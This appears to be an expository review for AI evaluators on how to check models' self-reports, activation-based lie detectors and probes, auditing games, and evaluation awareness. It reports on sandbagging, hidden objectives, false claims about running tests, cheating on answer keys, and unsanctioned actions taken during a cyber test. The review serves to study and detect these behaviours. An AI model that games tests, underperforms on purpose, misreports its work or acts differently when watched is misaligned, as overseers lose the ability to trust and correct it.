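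The adapter also produces false confessions. With it, 33.0% of responses from two sandbagging models contained reports of sandbagging, as did 15.8% of responses from similar models that did not sandbag. Such a response is about twice as likely from a sandbagging model. An evaluator who initially put the chance of sandbagging at 10% should raise it to about 19% after one such response, which is a reason to investigate further but far from enough to conclude that the model is sandbagging. On another model, trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviours but never the aim that connected them.

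All these methods change the model, so an evaluator also has to check whether the model trained to report on itself is the one the public uses. OpenAI and Li et al. train the same weights that produce ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter and switches it off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot alter the main model's behaviour. Outsiders can attach adapters to open models, but the developer would have to do it for a closed model.

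### Future behaviour

A model that can describe itself accurately should be able to predict what it would do. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than outsiders can. The researchers asked a model questions such as "If you had to continue this list of animals, what would be the second letter of your answer?", then had it continue the list in a separate conversation and compared its prediction with the result. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

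The researchers then trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). Extra training examples did not close the gap.

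In a second experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. The model's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the predictions depended on something other than memorised facts about the old version.

Critics doubt that the first experiment demonstrates introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model could predict itself better than another model can because the two differ in their training data and in how they learn. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the model might work out its answer to the hypothetical question without writing it down, then report the second letter. This would use the model's own processing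 but would not require it to represent anything about its own states. This second objection matters more to philosophers than to evaluators, who mainly need the prediction to be right.

The limits that Binder and colleagues found matter more for evaluators. Models could not predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in when a user questioned its answer (Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%). Predicting an agent's work on a programming task is more like these cases than like predicting a single letter.

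What models say about their conduct in general is an even worse guide to what they do. Before the programming tasks, Ozer and Nti gave the same models 200 written dilemmas each, with a choice between an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 never chose the shortcut, but GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated in 103 of 120 programming attempts and Kimi K3 in 83. The comparison is slightly unfair because the dilemmas described different tasks and the programming instructions conflicted. When Ozer and Nti added a statement that the specification took priority, no model cheated in 280 attempts. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the dilemmas alone would have badly misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol.

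An evaluator can usually avoid relying on a model's prediction of its own behaviour by running the model in the situation the prediction describes. For example, if the model's output states that it would admit to skipping tests, the evaluator can disable the test command in 100 tasks and count how often the output discloses that the tests were not run. Evaluators are most tempted to treat a prediction as evidence when the situation is too dangerous or expensive to stage, but nobody can check the prediction in those cases.

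### Internal states

No log records whether the coding assistant believed that the tests had passed. To test whether models can report internal states at all, researchers put a known state into the model and ask about it. Anthropic first reported this experiment, called concept injection, in 2025, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the details:

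1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "dust".
2. Subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern associated with dust.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the pattern to the activations in some trials and nothing in others.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently reported detecting a thought before the word for the concept appeared in its answer, and then named the concept correctly. Without the requirement about order, a model that had already written about dust could have inferred the thought from its own text.

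At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make the model say yes more often, so the patterns were not just making it more likely to agree.

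With this wording, a claim to have noticed a particular concept was good evidence, but a denial was weak evidence because the model missed about four in five injections. The model's answers were unreliable when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% with one, and only 2 of 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had noticed the concept. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent other details in a correct answer, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

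#### Replications on open models

Outsiders can't run this experiment on Claude, but they have repeated it on models whose weights they can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports the effect in Qwen-32B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, with no false alarms on three wordings of the question but some on others.

The same study found that detection depends heavily on training after the initial text-prediction stage. Without this later training, Gemma reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials with no injection and about 40% of trials with an injection, so its answers gave no information about whether a thought had been injected. The finished version made no false reports, but at a moderate injection strength it detected only 10.8% of injections. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with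 refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suspect that developers' training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would suppress some true reports along with the false ones.

Singh and colleagues questioned what the models were detecting. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported injections in these trials too. Even when given a third answer option for a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't tell manipulated prompts from injections. They may therefore have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude this way, so their result weakens Lindsey's interpretation but does not refute it.

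Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, examined how difficult such tasks are. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple probe that read the activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it did almost as well on a very early version of the model, which could itself only guess. The disturbance left an obvious trace, so a model could find it without any general ability to examine its own workings. When the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

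These experiments show that some reports depend on internal states, but they give little support to the coding assistant's statement that it believed the tests had passed. Researchers could score the injection trials because they had chosen the state and could compare the model's report with it. Nobody chose the assistant's belief, so its statement can't be checked in the same way. An evaluator with white-box access might learn more by reading the assistant's activations, using probes or tools that translate them into text.

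### Experience and welfare

In a welfare interview, someone asks a model about its preferences, or whether it is content or distressed. Evaluators can't use logs, outcomes or injected patterns to establish whether the model feels anything, and researchers don't agree on what evidence would establish it.

The case for conducting and recording such interviews is mostly moral. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) calls for urgent research on AI welfare and cites Bostrom and Shulman's view that people who create AI systems are obliged to consider those systems' welfare. If models do have interests, ignoring everything they say about those interests could be a serious mistake. Complete records also have a practical use, because a developer may withdraw a model before anyone has a good way to assess its reports, and the records would let later researchers return to them. Researchers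 can also compare records from successive versions, and if the answers changed, they would have a reason to ask what the developer had changed in training.

A model's answers about itself arguably deserve little weight, because many things other than its inner states can produce them. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing only the framing shifted the self-reports of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concludes that a statement such as "our AI reports being content" deserves scepticism. Some models in Lindsey's experiment described emotional reactions to an injected concept, but the experiment could not show whether anything in the model corresponded to them. If training teaches models to deny having inner states, as the Gemma results suggest, then a denial of feelings is no better as evidence.

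*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* proposes pairing what models say with tests of what they do, and checking whether their answers to a welfare questionnaire stay the same when the questions are reworded without changing the meaning. If a model says it prefers one kind of task and keeps choosing that task even when it has to give something up, that is decent evidence of a stable preference. It does not show that the model feels anything, since a program can pursue a goal consistently without any experience. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep these interviews, but should give them almost no weight when concluding whether a model suffers or is content.

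### A protocol for asking

An evaluator who wants to use self-reports as evidence can reduce these problems in five steps:

1. **Write down the check first.** For each question, decide which log, outcome or intervention could show that the answer is false. If there isn't one, label the answer as unchecked in the report.
2. **Vary the wording.** Ask each question in several ways, in new conversations, with the options in a different order. Include versions in which an honest model would say yes and others in which it would say no.
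3. **Include control questions with known answers.** Ask about things that the model certainly did and certainly did not do.
4. **Ask a comparison model that lacks the state in question.** This could be an earlier checkpoint or a version without the relevant training.
5. **Disclose any training on such answers.** The developer should say whether it trained the model on statements about itself, and in which direction.

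Li and colleagues found that the way questions are asked affects what even a model trained to confess will admit. The model admitted more when the first question was multiple-choice than when it was open-ended, and it was less willing to call its behaviour harmful than non-compliant. An evaluator should publish every version of the questions and every answer, because someone who tries ten wordings can usually find one that produces the answer they want.

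For controls, Cooney and colleagues wrote 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 about matters such as age and hair colour, on which the model had no hidden belief. Each model needs its own controls because rates of false confession vary between models. When the researchers asked about four bad habits, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

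The coding assistant's logs show which runs included a test, so an evaluator can easily set up controls. Suppose the evaluator picks 50 runs with a test and 50 without, and asks the assistant after each one whether it ran the tests. It admits to skipping them in 45 of the 50 runs without a test, and falsely says it skipped them in 5 of the 50 with one. An admission is then nine times as likely when the tests did not run. The admissions still wouldn't be accurate enough to count rare deceptions. If 3 of 500 runs lacked a test, the assistant would admit to about 3 of those and falsely report skipping tests in about 50 others. But the evaluator could use the admissions to choose which 53 or so transcripts to read first.

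Comparison models can show that a correct confession is uninformative. Cooney and colleagues also questioned a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. It correctly answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?", but the unmodified Llama had given the same answer, so the yes was not evidence of the objective. For a closed model, the evaluator would need the developer to supply the comparison model. The most basic of the three access levels already includes checkpoints.

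Outsiders can't carry out the last step themselves, because an answer looks the same whether or not the developer trained the model to give it. As with the chain of thought, they should ask for the grading instructions. They should also ask for any system prompt that tells the model how to describe itself, and whether the developer trained the model on the test itself. Singh and colleagues excluded specially trained models from their experiments because such training can give a model a narrow skill at that task. A developer that had trained its model to detect injected concepts could truthfully report a high score, and readers who didn't know about the training would overestimate how much else the model can report about itself.

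## Checking claims based on internal activations

An evaluator with white-box access can look in the coding assistant's activations for signs of what it believed, instead of asking it. Suppose the developer saved the activations from the three deceptive runs, applied a lie detector to them and reports that it found no sign of lying. The developer offers this as evidence that the assistant made honest mistakes. The record is a few thousand numbers per token, and "no sign of lying" is an interpretation of them, so the evaluator mostly has to check that interpretation.

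### Four ways to read activations

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activation's numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies, so that dishonest ones tend to score higher. The probe may instead pick up another difference between the two sets. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a survey of the field, warns that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that some deception probes often flag fiction and role-play, where the model is making things up but deceiving nobody.

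A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a long list. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is active and names the feature, for example "AI regulation".

Steering, like concept injection, changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers can steer a model towards honesty by adding the difference between its average activations on honest and dishonest replies.

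Other tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the natural language autoencoder, which has two parts that are trained together. A verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

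| Method | What the evaluator observes | What the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for each token or reply | That a high score means lying, and not something that usually accompanies it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features are active, and how strongly | That the feature's name fits this case |
| Steering | How the output changes | That the pattern represents honesty, and that the model uses it when nobody is steering |
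| Activation-to-text tool | A description and, for an autoencoder, how well it allows reconstruction | That the description is true |

### Descriptions that sound right

The reconstruction test establishes less than is claimed in "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", the subtitle of Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. For example, if the verbaliser writes "the user is a doctor" whenever the coding assistant is about to skip a test, the reconstructor can learn what that phrase stands for and rebuild the activation perfectly, so the false description passes the reconstruction test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise notes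 a warning that nothing in the training objective forces the descriptions to be faithful.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that training a verbaliser for reconstruction increased the amount of detail it invented. They slowed the increase by training it on the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used one model to recover the source text from the activation and another to answer questions about that text, so a person can inspect the recovered text. This improved recovery of the text's gist by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best earlier method, and of its details by up to 9.3 points.

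An accurate description of a model's activations is still no use to an evaluator if it only repeats the text the model was reading, which is already in the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions go beyond that text, using models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three such models, all made from one base model, processed identical text, and the verbaliser gave three different answers, so the difference must have come from the activations. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reading activations can in theory give a monitor an advantage over one that reads the transcript only if the activations contain something that the input does not, as they did here.

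Evaluators often receive a modified model, such as a version without refusal training, and a verbaliser trained on the original model may not work on it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verbaliser still worked on lightly retrained versions of its original model. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model tested, which is also the one most like a commercial system.

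### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find out what it is. This tests whether a method helps an investigator reach the right conclusion.

In the 2025 game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, the hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective. Further training taught it to conceal that objective.

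Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and failed. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The result supports giving evaluators deeper access, but it can't show how much the activations contributed, because every successful team could also search the documents that had taught the model the objective.

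#### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each of 56 models. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It sent the model text without chat formatting, so that the model continued the text instead of answering as an assistant, and a helper model wrote many varied openings. An evaluator of a closed model would probably have to ask for this kind of access, since most chat products add the formatting automatically.

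All five white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Steering towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models trained most strongly against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

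Some failures came from the investigator. One model secretly wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Clues from internal activations did help in another case, where a model hid its opposition to AI regulation. The investigator recognised this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, while two black-box tools succeeded in 15.

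A more capable investigator might make better use of the readings. The flaws were also deliberately added to one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and real ones might be harder to find. For black-box questioning, *How to train your model organism* (2026), which also used an AI investigator to find planted biases, found that success rose with how often the model's outputs stated its bias (a correlation of 0.79). Questioning therefore works worst on models whose outputs least often state their faults, and an evaluator would most want another method for those models.

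#### The sandbagging games

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game in which questioning failed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which, code-named Cedar and Oak, deliberately did badly on tests. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many kinds of task unless the prompt contained a password, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The investigators could compare the models with a small one they knew to be harmless.

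The investigators spent 160 person-hours working with transcripts, prompts and probes, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, including a copy of the small comparison model padded with layers that did nothing. They concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

The deception probes had given Cedar high scores across many tests. But the opposing team had trained two models to overuse double negatives, expecting this to trigger false alarms, and it did. The investigators could see the false alarms but had no clean way to remove them. They were also unsure whether the probes had learned to detect deception at all, so they relied mainly on prompting, which misled them. The activations were better evidence than the answers in this case, but the investigators had no way to know that at the time.

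The investigators were given another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer exposed it by sharply raising its scores. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time and partly because the same training improved harmless models, in one case by 10 percentage points on a science test. One team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often any of these methods works.

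### Lie detectors compared

Liars' Bench, which Goyal, Cen and Ho used in their experiment on access, is the broadest test of lie detectors from 2025. Kretschmar and colleagues built it from 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open models. Some of the models were told to lie, and others had learned to lie in training. Detectors did worst when it was impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied. Cooney and colleagues note that in many settings, both probes and a method based on token probabilities had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5, which is what guessing would score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared.

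A detector can score poorly on such a test because the test is flawed. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held beliefs contradicting what they said. They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning, and tested four detectors on them.

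| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy on the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Chain of thought | 0.82 |
| "Did-You-Lie" probe | Activations, after a follow-up question about lying | 0.65 |
| Earlier probe and token-probability classifier | Activations; probabilities of yes and no | 0.50 and 0.52, near chance |

On models that were only instructed to lie, the last three detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85. The judge's score of 0.82 overstates its performance, because the researchers kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They concluded that no current detector could support a high-confidence claim about what a model believes, though a detector might still be useful alongside other evidence.

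They also rechecked a well-known earlier result, in which a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. The published code set the alarm threshold wrongly, and once that was corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Later results were better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, the largest such collection so far. Some of the probes read many layers and tokens together. They tested these probes on denials of hidden goals, using seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models.

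A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An evaluator could use this method with grey-box access.

Probes had a clearer advantage in catching agents that secretly worked on a second task. Their AUROC was 0.987 on one set of tests, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. The difference was more noticeable with false alarms held to 1%, where the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps taken by the largest Qwen model than a monitor running Kimi K3 did. The probe also cost far less to run. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the text monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, and safety filters blocked many requests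 to monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data, so a detector in use would probably do a little worse.

A probe's ability to detect lies can depend on how the prompt describes the user. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt described a free user, it caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs when it is responding to free users. An evaluator who tested only with a free account would have found little evidence of deception.

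### When lies are rare

AUROC and balanced accuracy do not depend on how common lies are, but the meaning of an alarm does. Take a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, and apply it to 100,000 replies of which one in 1,000 is a lie:

- Of the 100 lies, it flags 95.
- Of the 99,900 honest replies, it flags 999.
- It raises 1,094 alarms, and 95 of them, about 9%, are correct.

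Half the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in 1,050. On the coding assistant's 500 runs, three of which are deceptive, the same detector would flag about three deceptive runs and five honest ones, few enough for an evaluator to read them all.

As with graders, false alarms distort any count of rare lies. Here, if the estimated false-alarm rate were off by only a tenth of a percentage point, the count would be off by about 100, which is as many as there are lies. To measure a false-alarm rate near 1% to within a tenth of a point, an evaluator would need about 38,000 replies known to be honest, with labels more accurate than usual. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their own collection are wrong.

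The usual remedy is to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The later layers can remove false alarms, but they can catch a lie that the probes missed only if something else sends them the transcript. An outsider who receives statistics from such a system should ask which layer produced them.

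### Evidence from the wrong case

Readings can also mislead in a report, because few readers can tell whether a list of features is relevant to the case. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, a study presented in July. An AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote ten reports on each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, for a total of 600. For each report, it received the passage, the same instructions and one of ten versions of an evidence package.

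Some packages contained notes on the passage's wording. Others contained readings from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage: sparse autoencoder features, the words its middle layers tended to predict, its response to steering, and short descriptions of its activations. In the control version, the readings had the same format but came from a different passage. The auditor was not told this, but its instructions were to cite an item only if it directly supported a finding.

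Human reviewers, who had first written their own account of each passage, scored the reports from four of the versions from 1 to 5.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the wording | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

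The auditor cited about as many items per report when the readings came from the wrong passage (9.65) as when they came from the right one (10.13). In 39 of the 60 control reports, it reached mostly correct conclusions but severely misused the evidence, because it had read the passage properly and then cited irrelevant readings as support. A reader who checked only the conclusions would have accepted these reports, and only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

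Almost any citation of the wrong readings counts as misuse, so the perfect score for misuse is less striking than it looks. Both models were small, and Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The passage also contained the right answer. An auditor checking a claim about the coding assistant's belief would have no such text, so the wrong readings might also lead them to the wrong conclusion.

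If a developer supplies activation readings with an explanation of what they mean, the evaluator can ask for readings from several other runs, remove the labels, and test whether the person or model interpreting them can match them to the right transcripts. If the interpreter does no better than chance, the readings are not evidence about any particular run.

### What to check when the developer supplies the readings

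The evaluator has to establish that the reported activations came from the named model and the stated input. If the model's weights are open, the evaluator can recompute the activations. If the model is closed, an evaluator inside the company can watch the calculation or choose the inputs without warning the developer in advance, and attested hardware could give outsiders similar assurance. The developer should also state which layers and tokens it read and which probes it tried, because otherwise it could try 30 probes and truthfully report only the one that found nothing.

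The evaluator should next check that the probe has been validated for this property in this model. A probe that detects lies about geography may not detect false reports of testing. The evaluator should ask for the probe's results on labelled coding runs by the same version of the assistant, with the threshold fixed beforehand. The test set should include harmless runs that resemble false reporting, such as a model writing a sample test report for documentation. The comparison data also matter. In the sandbagging game, the probes made one harmless model look suspicious because the investigators had calibrated them on a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared with a larger set.

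Known lies by the coding assistant are fairly easy to create. If a tool result shows that two tests failed and the assistant reports that all of them passed, it has contradicted that result. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on falsehoods of this type. The disputed runs are harder because they contain no test result. Good performance on the easy cases therefore only partly validates the probes.

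Validating the detector on similar lies makes a large difference to what evaluators can infer when it flags none of the three reports. Suppose it flags 1% of honest reports and 73% of lies like these, and its errors are independent. It would flag none of the three about 2% of the time if all were lies and 97% of the time if all were honest, so the absence of flags would favour honest mistakes by about 50 to 1. If it caught only 30% of such lies, it would miss all three about 34% of the time, and the same result would favour honest mistakes by less than 3 to 1.

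Testing a claim that a feature caused the behaviour requires changing the feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the developer says that a "tests already passed" feature led to the false reports, weakening that feature should make the assistant run the tests or report that it hadn't, more often than weakening a random pattern of the same size does. Researchers also use this method, called steering, to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Very strong steering can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to what the feature is said to represent, so the evaluator should see results at several strengths and check that the model still works normally on other tasks.

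Activation patching is a more precise intervention, in which researchers run the model on an original input and on an altered one that changes its answer, then copy activations from the original run into the altered run at one layer and token. If the original answer comes back, that location carries information the answer depends on. Yoo used this to find where Gemma distinguishes what a rule requires from what it merely permits. Copying activations at the last token of the prompt restored about 20% of the lost preference for the right answer at layer 7 and 14% at layer 8, both above a threshold of about 9%. With a differently worded prompt, no location exceeded the threshold. A developer could truthfully report only the prompt that worked, so the evaluator should choose some of the prompts.

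### What Anthropic uses its tools for

Anthropic probably has more experience with these methods than any outside evaluator. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the company's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term attempt to explain models' mechanisms completely, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Turning activations into text has been more successful, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team also uses internal evidence to investigate incidents, where the dispute is often about what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

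Lindsey gives declining monitorability as one reason for the change, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This makes activations more valuable but doesn't make the readings more accurate, and the team says its tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. By the same standard, if a lie detector finds no sign of lying, that result could not establish alone that the coding assistant's mistakes were honest, but it could add to other evidence, such as how the assistant behaves after someone edits its reasoning.

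## Finding out whether a model behaves differently under test

The coding assistant may have recognised the tasks as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaved better than it does for customers. The figure of 3 in 500 could therefore mislead even if the 500 transcripts are genuine and complete and nobody altered a tool result. A second batch with much the same count wouldn't rule this out, because it would contain the same clues as the first.

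### Suspecting a test, saying so and acting on it

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models could often tell the difference when asked, but the study did not show how often they think about it unprompted or whether it affects what they do. A model can suspect a test without writing that down, and even a written suspicion may not change its behaviour.

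Counting how often models disclose that they recognise a test can make their awareness appear to be falling when it is rising. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

A model's activations also show more awareness of being tested than its text does. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results from natural language autoencoders, which found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

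A later figure from the UK institute is much higher. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, 凤凰网 reported in December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further, writing in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

If the same rate applied to the coding assistant, only about 20 of its 500 runs would be free of any such thought. Even if none of those 20 contained a deception, the true rate of deception in runs like them could be as high as 14%. But Mythos 5.2 may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the 96% does not show that the thought changed its behaviour. If the model has the same thought just as often while working for customers, the tests may still be a fair sample of its conduct.

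The best evidence that models act on a suspicion of being tested comes from experiments that change the suspicion but not the task. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with an older model, o3, by editing its chain of thought. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing reasoning about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning into runs that had none lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness therefore explained only part of o3's good behaviour, since the model still acted covertly in 13.2% of the runs where it had reasoned about being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said the researchers did not fully know why the effect was incomplete.

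*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a newer result from an outsider with ordinary access. To a task on which Claude models often cheat, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

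A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more capable or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs in the UK institute's July cybersecurity test. The model said it believed the targets were simulated, and this belief, if sincere, may have made the attacks more likely. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones during a test could make the same mistake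 in ordinary use.

### Measuring the difference in behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly. An evaluator gives the model the same tasks in two settings, one with the features of a test and the other as close as possible to ordinary use, scores both in the same way and subtracts:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the average score in the test-like setting and P_D the average in the use-like one. ED, the evaluation differential, is defined separately for each behaviour, so a model could have a large differential for deception and none for refusing dangerous requests. The definition doesn't require the model to recognise that it is being tested. A difference caused only by the wording of the prompt would also count, since it would make the test a poor guide to ordinary use.

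In an invented example, an evaluator runs a coding assistant on 500 tasks in the developer's test format, then on the same 500 tasks presented as jobs from customers. The assistant falsely reports having tested its code in 3 runs of the first set and 15 of the second. The difference in rates is 0.6% − 3.0%, or −2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4.3 to −0.8 if the runs are independent.

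| Claim | What the evaluator can now say |
|---|---|
| "The assistant sometimes reports tests that it never ran" | True, and the test-like runs alone were enough to show it |
| "It does this in 0.6% of runs" | Supported only for test-like runs |
| "It does this in fewer than 1% of customers' jobs" | Probably false: the use-like estimate is 3.0%, with an interval of 1.8% to 4.9% |

If the developer pooled the two sets, it would publish a score of 18 false reports in 1,000 runs. A model with nine false reports in each setting would get the same score, though its differential is zero. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove more generally that an average over both settings cannot identify the differential, however many runs it includes.

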